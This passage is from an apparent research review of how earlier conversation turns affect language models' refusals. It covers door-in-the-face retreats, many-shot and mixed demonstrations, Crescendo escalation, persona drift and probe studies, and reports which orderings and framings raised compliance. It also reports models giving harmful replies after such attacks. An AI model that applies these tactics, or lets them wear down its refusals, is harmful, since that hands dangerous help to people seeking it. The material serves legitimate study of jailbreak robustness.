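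An increase from 47% to 83% multiplies the odds of compliance by roughly 5.5. If an easier request beforehand had the same effect on a request that a model answers 1% of the time, the rate would rise to about 5%. A request that it answers once in a thousand tries would be answered about once in 180. Both increases would be serious for some kinds of harm, but neither would mean that the model complies with almost any request after one concession.

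The same factor might not apply this far from the boundary between refusing and answering. Jordan excluded a set of plainly harmful requests, then took others that a model had refused once and asked each four more times. Depending on the model, only 1.9% to 15.0% drew a mix of refusals and answers. The most lenient way of handling disagreements between judges raises these shares to between a fifth and a third. In a pilot on Haiku 4.5, changing the preceding conversation hardly affected how the model treated requests outside this mixed group.

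Models also differ in which requests they refuse. Jordan tried each of the six target requests from the 2026 study four times on each of two OpenAI models. GPT-5 mini refused five of the six at least three times, but the larger GPT-5.6 sol refused only one that often. A rise in compliance on these requests is therefore evidence about what a particular model is reluctant to answer, and other developers might consider some of the answers acceptable.

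### A harmless question first

Jordan ran the missing control, a harmless question on the same subject, but with a very different type of target request. Each of the 60 items in the main experiment ends with a request to name one real organisation of some type, such as an airline or an advertising agency, that is the worst in a given respect. The wording makes clear that the answer should be an opinion. These requests are contentious, but a full answer contains no dangerous instructions.

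The refusals were also unusual. Two AI coders independently classified the models' refusals of the direct requests. For 53 of the 60 items, both coders judged the objection to be that the model lacked the knowledge to answer and would only be guessing. There was no item for which both judged the objection to be that the request itself was wrong.

Jordan tested nine models in August 2026 and compared four conditions, with ten conversations per item in each:

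- In the direct condition, the small request is the whole conversation.
- In the warm-up condition, the model first answers a neutral factual question about the same type of organisation.
- In the retreat condition, the user first makes a much larger version of the request, which calls for a ranking of every such organisation, a statement that the ranking is objectively correct, and abuse of anyone who disagrees. The model's own reply stays in the context, and the small request follows.
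- In the unrelated-refusal condition, the user first makes the large request from an item on a different subject.

Two models from companies other than the tested model's developer judged each final reply, and a reply counted as compliance only if both labeled it that way. The judges saw the final request and reply but not the earlier conversation, which removes one way longer conversations can bias a judge. On a sample of 100 replies chosen to include difficult cases, a human reader agreed with the judges on 91% of the replies to which both judges gave the same label.

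The table gives compliance with the small request, in percent. The figures for unrelated refusals come from a companion run, where compliance with the direct requests differed from the main run by at most about two percentage points.

| Model | Direct | After a harmless warm-up | After an unrelated larger request | After a larger version of the same request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 29.3 | 10.8 | 44.0 | 65.8 |
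| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.7 | 0.0 | 3.7 | 17.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 0.3 | 16.3 | 32.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 20.3 | 4.7 | 13.5 | 37.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29.8 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 13.8 |
| GPT-5.6 sol | 58.8 | 41.0 | 35.3 | 43.3 |
| GPT-5 mini | 46.0 | 11.5 | 33.0 | 51.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.7 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 1.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 14.2 | 3.7 | 2.0 | 12.0 |

The harmless warm-up lowered compliance on all nine models, by 17.8 percentage points overall. The drop was statistically clear on all but Opus 4.8 and Opus 4.5, which rarely complied with the direct request, so their compliance had little room to fall. On GPT-5 mini, one earlier answer about the same type of organisation cut compliance from 46% to 11.5%.

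The fall in compliance is the opposite of what the general cooperation hypothesis predicts. It looks like dilution, in which a harmless exchange strengthens the picture of a careful assistant. But the models mostly objected to guessing, so the fall may have little to do with harm. An assistant that has just given a neutral, factual answer may continue in that manner, and naming the worst airline would break with it. Jordan could test this with a warm-up that asks for a harmless opinion. If the factual manner is responsible, compliance should fall less.

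The fall did not appear when Jordan repeated the experiment on six models with requests from public test collections, using only those that each model sometimes refused and sometimes answered. Most were for something usable, such as instructions, code or a message to send. The warm-up had no effect or raised compliance slightly. Jordan ran only one conversation per request in each condition, and the number of requests ranged from nine for GPT-5.6 sol to 144 for Haiku 4.5, so the test could have missed a moderate effect.

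Even this second set excluded the plainly harmful requests, which Jordan used only to measure how often models refuse them directly. The experiment therefore gives good evidence that a friendly factual exchange doesn't make models agree to everything, but it doesn't show how such an exchange affects their response to a request for dangerous help.

Jordan also left out requests that a separate filter stopped before the model could reply, reasoning that conversation can't affect such a filter. In the initial screening of 7,664 requests to Opus 5, the filter stopped 794 and the model itself refused 790. A user would have seen both as refusals, but an earlier answer could influence only the model's own, which were about half the total.

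### Asking for less after a refusal

The larger requests in Jordan's experiment reverse the order used in the foot-in-the-door technique, as in the door-in-the-face technique, where a person first makes a request so large that the other will refuse it and then makes a smaller one. In the original field experiment (Cialdini et al., 1975), 50.0% of people agreed to the smaller request after refusing the larger one, compared with 16.7% of those who heard only the smaller one.

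Jordan summarises later reviews of the human research, which found a reliable but small effect. The effect depends on the same person making both requests without a delay, and it is stronger for good causes. Psychologists still disagree about whether it comes from returning a concession, guilt, a sense of social responsibility or the contrast between the two requests.

The retreat raised compliance on four models, lowered it on three, and made no clear difference on the other two. Compliance rose by 36.5 points on Opus 5, and by between 13.7 and 25.8 points on Opus 4.5, Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5. It fell by 23.0 points on Gemini 3.1 Pro, and by about 16 points each on Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.6 sol.

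Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had answered the direct requests at similar rates, so their starting rates don't explain the difference between them. On 29 of the 60 items, the retreat made Opus 5 more likely to comply and Gemini 3.1 Pro less likely, so the difference doesn't come from the models responding to different items either.

The result for Opus 5 needs careful interpretation because the judges marked its first reply, to the larger request, as a full refusal in only 57.5% of conversations. It complied with the small request 42.3% of the time after a full refusal and at least 97% of the time after any other kind of first reply. The higher rate is unsurprising if it had already ranked some of the organisations. About three-fifths of its compliant replies to the small request therefore came from conversations that did not begin with a full refusal.

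Some of the effect remains without those conversations. When Jordan kept only the full refusals and compared compliance item by item, Opus 5's compliance still rose by 33.7 points, or 27.0 when items with more refusals counted for more. But this comparison selects conversations by what the model said in them, so it doesn't rule out other explanations as well as a controlled experiment would.

The unrelated larger requests help to separate the effect of a refusal from the effect of retreating to a smaller version of the same request. After an unrelated larger request, compliance rose by 16.8 points on Opus 5 and 10.7 on Opus 4.5. It showed no clear change on Sonnet 5 or Opus 4.8, and fell by 11.8 to 30.5 points on the other five models. On every model, compliance was higher after a larger version of the same request than after an unrelated one, by 0.7 to 22.8 points. This difference was statistically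 clear on seven models.

Jordan suggests that a model continues the policy set out in its last reply. A model that has declined to rank every airline because it lacks the evidence can still offer one hedged opinion without contradicting itself. But a refusal to write a harmful document also covers a shorter version of it. This would explain why following a large request with a smaller one could help with getting opinions but not usable content.

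The results on requests from public collections support this only in part. The retreat did not clearly raise compliance for any model, and compliance fell by 13.3 points for Opus 5, the model with the largest gain on opinions. That fall could be chance, because Opus 5 had only 30 requests. When Jordan kept only conversations in which the model had refused the larger request, compliance fell by 16.0 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 28.0 for Gemini 3 Flash.

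The models on which the technique backfired may have recognized the tactic, as people sometimes do. Jordan found no mention of persuasion in 5,400 replies from the retreat condition, but visible replies can't settle the matter. In the study by Meincke and colleagues, some models identified persuasion attempts in the reasoning they wrote before replying.

Changing the request had a much larger effect than changing what came before it. Jordan rewrote 265 requests for usable content to ask for an explanation of the same topic instead, and tried each new version four times as a direct request. The models answered 263 of the new versions all four times, though they had sometimes refused each of the originals. If a study changes both the conversation and the final request, as many realistic attacks do, researchers could easily mistake the effect of the request for an effect of the conversation.

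### Conversations that open with a refusal

If an earlier answer makes further answers more likely, an earlier refusal might make them less likely. In *Multi-lingual Multi-turn Automated Red Teaming for LLMs*, Singhania, Dupuy and colleagues (2025) had one model write the user's side of five-exchange conversations with six other models, in seven languages, and pursue a harmful subject throughout. The attack succeeded in 54.7% of all conversations. Of the 29% that opened with a refusal, it succeeded in only 6.6%.

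Singhania and colleagues attribute the difference to the refusal, which stays in the context for the rest of the conversation. That may be part of the explanation, but comparing the two percentages overstates the refusal's effect. A conversation counts as a success if any of its five replies is unsafe, and in 30.5% of conversations the first reply was already unsafe. The 54.7% average includes those conversations, and almost by definition none of them opened with a refusal.

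Removing these immediate successes gives a fairer comparison. About 40% of the conversations began with a reply that was neither a refusal nor unsafe, and the published averages imply that roughly 55% of those later produced an unsafe reply. The gap between 55% and 6.6% is still very large, so the counting rule is not the main problem.

The main problem is that models refuse blatant requests more often than mild ones, and a conversation that opens with a blatant request will tend to continue with requests that are also easy to recognise as harmful. The first refusal could then predict later refusals without causing any of them.

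An example with invented figures shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose half the conversations concern a mild subject and half a blatant one. Models refuse the opening request in 4% of the mild conversations and 54% of the blatant ones, or 29% overall. Later in the conversation, the attack succeeds in 80% of the mild cases and 1% of the blatant ones, whatever the first reply was. The attack therefore succeeds in about 6% of the conversations that opened with a refusal and 54% of the others. These rates almost exactly match the observed ones, even though the refusal has no effect in the example.

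Opening requests from a public collection of direct harmful questions were refused 49% of the time, compared with 12% for those that human testers wrote for the study. The public ones also led to fewer successful attacks. But a request's content matters beyond its chance of being refused immediately. Two sets of machine-written openings were both refused about 27% of the time, but their success rates after five exchanges differed by more than ten percentage points.

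The choice of judge affects all of these rates. Singhania and colleagues used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to decide which replies were unsafe. When they used Llama Guard 3, Meta's classifier for unsafe content, the success rates were four to five times lower. After a manual check, they concluded that Llama Guard 3 had missed many violations.

Jordan's unrelated-refusal condition is better evidence about cause, because the experiment determined which conversations opened with an unreasonable request, and the final request was the same in every condition. Compliance fell for five of the nine models. On requests from public collections, it fell for every model with at least 20 such requests. An earlier refusal therefore probably makes many models more cautious, though by less than the gap between 54.7% and 6.6% suggests. Two of the Opus models became less cautious on the opinion requests.

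A change of subject could explain some of this. Jordan's warm-ups were harmless questions on the same subject as the final request, while the unrelated refusals concerned a different subject. To separate the effect of changing the subject from the effect of the earlier answer or refusal, the experiment would also need a harmless warm-up question on a different subject.

### How much precedent explains

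The precedent hypothesis fits the commitment results well, since models that had answered an easier request of the same kind became much more likely to answer the target request. In the same research, neither related notes from the user nor a general promise to help had a similar effect, which is consistent with the hypothesis. Precedent also explains why Opus 5 almost always named one organisation after ranking several.

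The hypothesis's formula counts only harmful answers, but a small extension would let refusals count against compliance, as they do in the inference account. The extended hypothesis fits the fall in compliance after unrelated refusals on five of Jordan's models, but not the rise on Opus 5 and Opus 4.5.

The extended hypothesis is harder to reconcile with the order of the results. If similar requests set the strongest precedents, refusing a larger version of the same request should reduce compliance more than refusing a request on another subject. Jordan found the reverse on all nine models. The content of the refusal, or the contrast between an outrageous request and a modest one, seems to matter. A simple count of earlier answers and refusals leaves out both.

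Precedent also doesn't explain why compliance with opinion requests fell on every model after the harmless warm-up. A factual answer about airlines sets no precedent for insulting one, so compliance should have stayed the same. Dilution or a change of manner would have to explain the drop.

Jordan used the same fixed version of GPT-5 mini as Meincke and colleagues, and the effect of the earlier exchange depended greatly on its type. An easier request of the same kind raised the model's compliance by 33.1 points in Meincke and colleagues' experiment, while a harmless factual question lowered it by 34.5 points in Jordan's. The two results don't directly compare precedent with general cooperation, because the final requests were for chemical instructions in one case and opinions in the other, and the researchers judged the replies differently.

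A proper test of precedent against general cooperation would use one set of harmful requests and vary only the exchange before them. The model would first answer an easier request of the same kind, a harmless question on the same subject, or a harmless question on an unrelated one. Precedent would make the model more likely to answer the harmful request only in the first case, while general cooperation would do so in all three. Automated attacks inspired by the foot-in-the-door effect don't provide this comparison, because they usually escalate over several steps and adapt to the model's replies.

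Even then, a single warm-up would be a weak test of general cooperation. In the worked example of the inference account, one harmless answer multiplied the odds that the assistant answers anything by only about 1.04. An effect that small would raise a 30% compliance rate by less than one percentage point, too little to detect in Jordan's 600 conversations per model in each condition. If harmless help weakens refusal this gradually, the effect will appear only after many exchanges.

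## Does a long run of harmless help weaken refusal?

A single harmless exchange may do very little. In *ALTSTEER* (2026), the share of harmful requests that activated a refusal signal inside the model fell only from 93.0% to 89.5% after one harmless question and answer. Researchers have studied longer runs by filling the context with prepared examples, which gives them close control, and by following long conversations, which are closer to ordinary use.

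### Mixing harmless and harmful examples

Dai and Patel put up to 128 demonstrations before a harmful request and varied how many of them were harmless. They tested four finished chat models: Gemma-4-31B, Llama-3.1-8B, OLMo-3.1-32B and GPT-OSS-20B. Each harmless demonstration paired an everyday request from a public collection with a helpful answer, and each harmful one paired a harmful request with an answer that complied. A model modified to remove its refusals wrote both sets of answers.

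Dai and Patel presented the demonstrations as earlier chat turns, each cut to 2,000 characters, and normally put the harmless ones first. Each conversation ended with one of 1,404 harmful requests from three public test sets. They tried each request with two random selections of demonstrations and used a classifier, WildGuard, to identify refusals.

They compared the strict form of general cooperation (the total-count hypothesis) with precedent (the harmful-count hypothesis) and with a joint-count hypothesis, in which harmless demonstrations can amplify or dilute the effect of harmful ones. To test the total-count hypothesis, they fixed the number of demonstrations and raised the harmful share from zero to 100% in steps of 25 percentage points. If only the total mattered, compliance would have stayed level. On Gemma, Llama and OLMo it generally rose with the harmful share, and the differences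 were statistically clear at every total from 4 to 128. GPT-OSS rarely complied whatever the mixture. Its small differences were statistically clear at four of the six totals, but at none when the harmless demonstrations were harmful requests rewritten to be safe. The total-count hypothesis therefore fails on Gemma, Llama and OLMo, and neither kind of demonstration has much effect on GPT-OSS.

Harmless demonstrations could still have a weaker effect of their own. To look for one, Dai and Patel held the number of harmful demonstrations at 8, 16 or 32, varied the number of harmless ones, and fitted a logistic regression:

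logit P = b0 + b1 log(N_h + 1) + b2 log(N_b + 1)

P is the probability of compliance, and logit P is the logarithm of the odds, P/(1 − P). N_h and N_b are the numbers of harmful and harmless demonstrations. If b2 is zero, only the harmful demonstrations affect compliance. A positive b2 means that harmless demonstrations raise the probability of compliance (amplification), and a negative b2 means that they lower it (dilution).

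| Model | Compliance with no demonstrations | b2 | A 50% compliance rate after adding 63 harmless demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 22.4% | −0.201 | 30% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 33.8% | −0.178 | 32% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 15.7% | −0.012 (not significant) | 49% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 10.3% | +0.032 | 53% |

The last column is calculated from the formula, using natural logarithms. 63 harmless demonstrations add b2 × ln 64, or b2 × 4.16, to the log odds. On Gemma this is −0.84, which multiplies the odds by 0.43 and lowers compliance from 50% to about 30%. On GPT-OSS it is +0.13, which raises compliance from 50% to about 53%. Because the formula is logarithmic, early demonstrations have the most effect, and the first shifts the log odds as much as the last 32 combined.

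Harmless help raised compliance in only one of the four models, GPT-OSS, and the effect is tiny. A hundred harmless demonstrations would multiply its odds of complying by about 1.16, turning a 10% rate into 11.4%. By comparison, in the inference account's worked example, a hundred fully independent harmless answers multiplied the odds that the assistant answers every request by 62. Dai and Patel suggest that OpenAI may have trained GPT-OSS to resist long runs of harmful examples but not mixtures of harmful and harmless ones.

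Dai and Patel suggest that the dilution on Gemma and Llama comes from a stronger picture of a harmless assistant, even though the harmless requests had almost nothing to do with safety. That is plausible, but the regression doesn't separate this explanation from an effect of context length. Adding 63 demonstrations can lengthen the context by about 30,000 tokens, and they did not add the same amount of neutral filler for comparison.

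The regression also leaves out conversations with no harmful answers, the case most relevant to ordinary use. Every context it included had at least eight harmful answers, so b2 measures how harmless help changes their effect. Another of their results helps fill this gap for Llama, which complied 10.5 percentage points less often with 16 harmful and 48 harmless demonstrations than with an empty context. Since Llama generally complied less as the harmful share fell, 64 harmless demonstrations alone probably lowered its compliance at least as much.

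The choice of harmless requests made little difference to the overall pattern. Dai and Patel repeated the total-count test with the rewritten requests and with harmless questions that sound dangerous. If the inference account is right, the dangerous-sounding questions should act a little more like harmful ones, because an overcautious assistant might refuse them. On Llama, the evidence that the harmful share mattered was weaker with these questions when the context held only a few demonstrations, but on Gemma it was just as strong.

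### The order of the examples

With 32 harmful and 32 harmless demonstrations, compliance was highest when the harmful ones came last, just before the request. It was lower when the two kinds alternated or came in random order, and lowest when the harmful ones came at the beginning or in the middle. Compliance was 35 percentage points higher on Gemma, 19 on Llama and 13 on OLMo when the harmful demonstrations came last rather than first, but order made almost no difference on GPT-OSS.

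Recent harmless help can undo much of the effect of earlier harmful help. With 16 harmful and 48 harmless demonstrations, Gemma complied 51.1% of the time when the harmful ones came last and between 22% and 32% in the other orders. With no demonstrations, it complied 22.4% of the time.

This recency pattern is what would happen if models gave older evidence less weight, as they did in the dice experiments. It is evidence against a special "consistency pressure", because if an early commitment bound the model, the harmful demonstrations should have been most effective when they came first. There were small exceptions. When only a quarter of the demonstrations were harmful, Llama complied slightly more often with the harmful ones first (19.7%) than with the two kinds in random order (15.8%). The comparison also covers only the order of harmful and harmless answers, so it doesn't show what happens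 when an answer and a refusal are swapped.

Escalating conversations put the most harmful exchanges last, which is the most effective order on these models. If a person drops a dubious subject, asks fifty ordinary questions and then returns to it, the model's earlier answers about it should have much less influence.

Dai and Patel also tested the copying mechanism, in which repeating a friendly opening leads a model to comply. They began every demonstration answer with "Sure I can help with that!" and counted how often the model's own replies began the same way. Llama began 51.5% of its refusals with the phrase, so copying it did not always lead to compliance. Gemma began 52.1% of its compliant replies with it, but only 0.1% of its refusals.

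The phrase raised the compliance rate by 9 to 16 points on Llama and OLMo but lowered it by 19 to 23 points on Gemma, perhaps because so much eagerness looked suspicious. Repeated friendly openings can therefore make some models more likely to comply, but a model that copies the "Sure" can still refuse.

### When meaningless text works as well

An earlier experiment appears to contradict these results. Kim, Lee and colleagues (*What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, 2025) filled the context of Llama 3.1, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5 models with up to 128,000 tokens before asking a harmful question. On the Llama models, harmless questions and answers led to at least as many harmful replies as harmful questions and answers did. Repeating a single harmless example also led to harmful replies, as did essays and meaningless pseudo-Latin.

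Kim and colleagues interpret the success of harmless examples as a sign that models pick up a general tendency to respond, whatever the content. This is close to the general cooperation hypothesis, but their results with other filler are evidence against that hypothesis. If general cooperation caused the effect, replacing the answers with essays should remove it, because an essay doesn't show an assistant helping. Yet on several models the essays worked better than the answers.

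Their preferred explanation is length. They filled the same 128,000 tokens with 128, 512 or 2,048 harmful examples, and the success rate depended mainly on the number of tokens rather than the number of examples. But length alone doesn't explain all the results either, because the success rate peaked at different lengths for different kinds of text. With questions and answers, the success rate for most models peaked at around 500 to 1,000 tokens, fell, and then recovered near the maximum length. With essays, the peak came at roughly 4,000 to 16,000 tokens.

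Both studies tested Llama 3.1 chat models, so their disagreement over harmless examples can't come from a difference between model generations and probably comes from the design of the experiments. In their main tests, Kim and colleagues opened with an instruction that the model's normal restrictions no longer applied. With a plain instruction to be helpful, the models mostly resisted, though harmful replies rose near the maximum length. The filler may therefore have changed how the model handled a hostile instruction, rather than weakening refusal by itself.

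The choice of test requests also made a rise more likely. Kim and colleagues used 50 harmful requests, none of which the models they screened had answered under the plain instruction. If a model refuses every request at the start, a change of context can raise compliance but can't lower it. Dai and Patel's models started with compliance rates between 10% and 34%, which left room for dilution to appear. Those rates also suggest that their test sets included milder requests, which a model is less likely to refuse every time.

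Kim and colleagues pasted their examples into one prompt as text labelled "User" and "Assistant", while Dai and Patel used real chat turns. A model trained to treat marked assistant turns as its own might learn more from them than from pasted text. Dai and Patel's longest contexts were also at most about half as long as those where Kim and colleagues saw the late rise.

The difference in judges probably explains less of the disagreement. Kim and colleagues used GPT-4o, which matched the correct label on 96% of a 500-reply sample, and told it that a reply agreeing to the request was probably harmful. WildGuard checked only whether the model refused. Both methods therefore mainly measured refusal, and neither shows whether the harmful replies were useful.

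The two results can both be right if harmless text helps an attack already under way but doesn't start one. Another finding by Kim and colleagues fits this reading. The base version of Llama-3.1-8B, before chat training, gave harmful answers after harmful examples but not after harmless ones. Compared with the base version, the chat version was harder to influence with harmful examples and easier to influence with harmless ones. They note that Meta reported training Llama 3.1 to resist many-shot attacks. Such training could teach a model to recognise a long series of harmful answers without preparing it for a hostile instruction followed by pages of harmless text.

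A longer context can also change how often a model refuses, even when the added text contains no hostile instructions, but the direction varies by model. When Hadeliya and colleagues added 200,000 random tokens to the tasks they gave AI agents, GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate rose from about 5% to 40%. Grok 4 Fast's rate fell from about 80% to about 10% according to the paper's abstract, or to about half its starting rate according to the results section. GPT-5's rate stayed high throughout.

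They put this padding after the task, so the test is less like a conversation. The padding also made the agents less capable overall. Grok 4 Fast completed almost none of the harmless tasks at 200,000 tokens, so its lower refusal rate did not mean it completed more harmful ones. GPT-4.1-nano's performance on harmless tasks halved, so its refusals may not have come from its safety training. Still, if a model refuses more just because the context is longer, its results in Dai and Patel's experiment would look like dilution. Only a filler condition could separate the two effects.

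### Ordinary long conversations

Real conversations differ from stacks of prepared examples because each reply responds to the last message and the user may be upset, persistent or attached to the model. OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) that its safeguards "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions" and that parts of the model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. In its example, ChatGPT correctly points to a crisis line when someone first mentions suicidal intent, but after many messages over a long period it might give an answer that goes against the safeguards.

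This admission is important because OpenAI can see how its product behaves in use. But it isn't evidence that harmless help weakens refusal, because OpenAI published no failure rates with it and did not identify a cause. In OpenAI's example, the conversation concerns distress from early on, so the user may have asked several times, reworded the request or obtained smaller concessions along the way, none of which would happen in a long series of requests for recipes.

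Training can also reduce the problem. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimated that its latest models stayed over 95% reliable in a new set of difficult long conversations. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reported that safe responses in long conversations had improved by 50% in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 16% in cases of harm to others. It gave no starting rates, so the remaining failure rate is unknown. OpenAI trained ChatGPT to be more cautious with an innocent-looking request when earlier turns contained signs of danger, so earlier turns can lower compliance as well as raise it.

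Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Personas?*, came closer to testing a long run of harmless help. They had seven models hold dialogues of more than 100 rounds, longer than 99.99% of the conversations in a large public collection. Some dialogues consisted of real users' ordinary requests, such as for recipes and travel plans. In others, the user interviewed the model about a character it was playing. The researchers cut each dialogue at ten points, from beginning to end, and at each one added a question from a test set that contains both unsafe questions and safe ones with similar wording.

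Most of the dialogues began with an instruction to play a fictional character, such as a vampire or the computer HAL 9000. At the start, models in character answered more unsafe questions than the same models without a character. As the dialogue went on, they refused more unsafe questions and behaved more like the models without a character. In the interviews, they also refused more safe questions.

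A hundred rounds of ordinary help coincided with more refusal, the opposite of what we would expect if cooperation generally made models more compliant. But the models were also drifting out of their assigned roles, which could have hidden a smaller decrease in refusal. Models without a role were given the same requests, and their refusal rate can't have fallen sharply, because the models with roles refused more as their behavior approached that of the models without one. Luz de Araujo and colleagues averaged these results over models and characters, so an individual model could have behaved differently.

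### Drift away from the assistant

Persona drift is a model's gradual movement away from its default assistant character during a conversation. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for it in the internal activations of Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They recorded each model's average activations while it played up to 275 roles, from consultant to ghost. They then subtracted the average over all the roles from the average for the default assistant, and called the resulting direction the Assistant Axis. A reply's position along this axis shows how closely the model's internal state resembles its usual assistant state.

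They then had other AI models play the user in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations for each of four subjects. During coding and writing help, the tested models drifted only slightly and stayed within their usual assistant range. They moved well outside it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical discussions about AI. All three tested models showed this difference with each of the three models that played the user.

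All four subjects can be harmless, so the amount of harmless conversation can't be causing the drift. Models stayed near the assistant end when users asked for bounded tasks, technical explanations or practical instructions. They moved away from it when users made emotional disclosures or pressed them to describe their own experience. Bread recipes and cover letters, the examples in the original hypothesis, are the kind of request that keeps a model near the assistant end.

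The drift matters for refusal because models gave more harmful answers when they were away from the assistant end. Lu and colleagues created 2,750 opening exchanges by combining roles with unrelated questions, then followed each with 440 harmful questions, one at a time. The correlation between the first reply's position and the rate of harmful second replies ranged from 0.39 to 0.52, depending on the model. Position therefore accounts for roughly 15% to 27% of the variation in that rate. First replies at the assistant end were very rarely followed by harmful second replies.

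The instruction to play the role was still in the context when the harmful question arrived, so the correlation doesn't show that distance alone makes a model harmful. The angel and demon roles are about equally far from the assistant, but the model gave more harmful answers when playing a demon. Pushing the activations towards the assistant end reduced harmful replies to prompts that assign the model a harmful role, which is some evidence that position has an effect of its own.

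In one of their case studies, harmless help restored refusal. The user told Qwen to play a broker of illegal financial information, and it answered several unethical requests. The user then asked for ordinary explanations and practical advice, and the model's replies moved back into the assistant range. Qwen had consistently complied before, but it refused the next harmful request in half of the repeated runs. This is only one conversation, and the final request concerned a different crime, which Qwen might have been more likely to refuse anyway. But the result fits Dai and Patel's finding that recent harmless examples weaken the effect of an older bad precedent.

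Coding sessions can produce a different kind of drift. In *CONTEXTECHO*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) collected 57 long sessions with AI coding agents, a few of them for writing rather than coding. At various points, the researchers copied the conversation, asked the model an unrelated question about itself in the copy, then discarded the copy so that the question could not affect the rest of the session. For example, when asked for its favourite programming language, a model that denied having preferences after filler text might name Python after a real session.

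Researchers ran 23 models on one session of 1,242 user turns. A judge model scored each reply from 0 to 3 for how well it kept the usual assistant manner. On 17 of the 23 models, the score was at least 0.30 points lower after the session than after meaningless filler of the same length, so length can't explain the difference.

Across all the sessions, the drift was already present at the first measurement and then declined slightly, rather than building up with continued cooperation. Most of these measurements gave the model a limited window of text, which could hide a gradual build-up, but full-length histories showed the same pattern. Agents sometimes replace older parts of a long session with a summary to save space. This did not remove the drift, and the average change across 169 such replacements was −0.03 points.

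The overall size of the effect is uncertain. Across the 57 sessions, the main judge's scores showed an average drop of 0.165 points on Claude Sonnet 5, but other judges' scores did not agree even on the direction of the effect. The effect also varies widely among newer models. In a September 2026 extension, Ding and colleagues found a drop of 1.20 points on Claude Opus 5 and almost none on GPT-6.

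These scores measure tone and stated preferences, not refusal. A model that starts saying it likes Python isn't necessarily more willing to help with a crime, and Ding and colleagues did not test whether the two changes occur together. Their results are also consistent with Lu and colleagues' results on coding, since a model's manner can change noticeably while its internal state stays within the usual assistant range.

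### Consistency with what?

Some of this drift could come from models staying consistent with their earlier turns. In the main comparison by Ding and colleagues, all 23 models read the same transcript, produced by Claude, so most of them were continuing another model's replies. Shuffled sessions and sessions about unrelated work changed the models' manner about as much as the original did, while filler did not. Transcripts from Anthropic's Claude Code shifted the same model about twice as much as transcripts from OpenAI's Codex did. The models seem to have moved away from their trained character and toward the manner of the replies they were reading, as in-context learning would predict.

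How much a conversation changes a model's style depends on the model and its partner as well as on the number of turns. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had pairs of models debate for 20 turns. Copies of the same model settled into a style characteristic of that model. In mixed pairs, Claude Haiku 4.5 pulled its partners strongly towards its own style, while GPT-4.1 nano shifted easily towards its partner's.

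In other cases, drift is a loss of consistency. The models that Luz de Araujo and colleagues tested moved away from a role that both their instructions and their own early replies had established. The model in OpenAI's example also departs from its early replies, although the result is dangerous instead of safe. It first gives a referral to a crisis line, and staying consistent with that cautious reply would mean continuing to refuse.

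Lu and colleagues tried to measure how much a model's position depends on its previous position. The content of the latest user message accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in the next reply's position, but only about 10% of the variation in the change from the previous reply. They conclude that position depends mostly on the latest message. If each message had instead pushed the model a little further from its previous position, the message should have predicted the change better.

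But the latest message also reflects the rest of the conversation. Someone who has spent ten turns discussing grief will probably write an eleventh message about grief, so the analysis can't fully separate the effect of the message from the effect of the history. An experiment could separate them by sending a model the same harmful request after a hundred coding questions, after a hundred messages about loneliness, and after filler of equal length. If harmless help itself weakens refusal, the model should comply more often after the coding questions than after the filler.

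## Does it matter that the model wrote the earlier replies itself?

A chat model might give special weight to its own past answers, or it might respond the same way to any text in the context, whether it wrote the text or the user pasted it in. Under either explanation, a model would write a harsh insult more readily after writing a mild one. An experiment can distinguish the two by keeping the mild insult in the context and changing only its apparent author.

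Since a model has no memory of writing a reply, authorship can matter only through the reply's assistant label and its wording, which is typical of that model. Researchers can change either one without changing the reply's substance.

### Removing the assistant labels

The most direct test with harmful requests is in *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, by Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues at Microsoft. They studied Crescendo, an attack that starts with innocent-looking questions and gradually moves towards a harmful request, referring back to the model's replies.

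The researchers used two versions of Meta's Llama-3-8B: the ordinary chat model and one with extra training with "circuit breakers", which disrupt the model's internal activity when it begins to produce harmful content. They carried out five successful attacks on the second version by hand, because automated judges' verdicts on whether an attack had succeeded did not always match their own.

For each model, they then trained a probe, a small classifier that uses the model's internal activations to predict whether each token of a reply came from a harmful or a harmless exchange. The training data contained 2,400 exchanges of each kind, each with one request and one reply. On tokens not used in training, the probe was correct 99.7% of the time for the ordinary model and 99.9% for the hardened one.

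Next, the researchers took the harmful final reply from each of the five conversations and kept its text fixed. They gave it to the model with only the last request before it, then with the last two exchanges, and so on back to the start. Each time, they recorded the share of the reply's tokens that the probe labelled harmful. The share tended to fall as the history grew. It usually fell most when they added the first earlier exchange, although one conversation did not follow this pattern.

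The wording of the final reply never changed, so the difference must come from the earlier context. But each added exchange contains both a user message and a reply, so this test can't separate their effects. Bullwinkel and colleagues therefore compared four inputs, each followed by the same final reply.

| What came before the final reply | Share of the reply that the probe labelled harmful |
|---|---|
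| The full conversation | Low |
| The same conversation as one user message | Almost the same |
| The full conversation with the model's earlier replies hidden | Higher in some conversations, little changed in others |
| Only a direct request for the harmful content | Much higher |

The single-message version tests whether the effect depends on the earlier replies appearing as the model's own turns. If it did, moving all of them into a user message should have weakened the effect, but the probe's readings hardly changed. The researchers also had the hardened model write a new reply to each single-message version, and it gave the harmful content in four of the five cases.

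Bullwinkel and colleagues tested whether the content of the earlier replies matters by blocking the model's attention to them, so they could no longer affect how it represented the final reply. In some conversations, the probe then scored the final reply as more harmful, so the earlier replies had been helping to make it register as harmless. In the others, the researchers suspect that the user's messages were the main influence. An earlier reply can therefore matter because of the facts and framing it adds, whoever wrote it.

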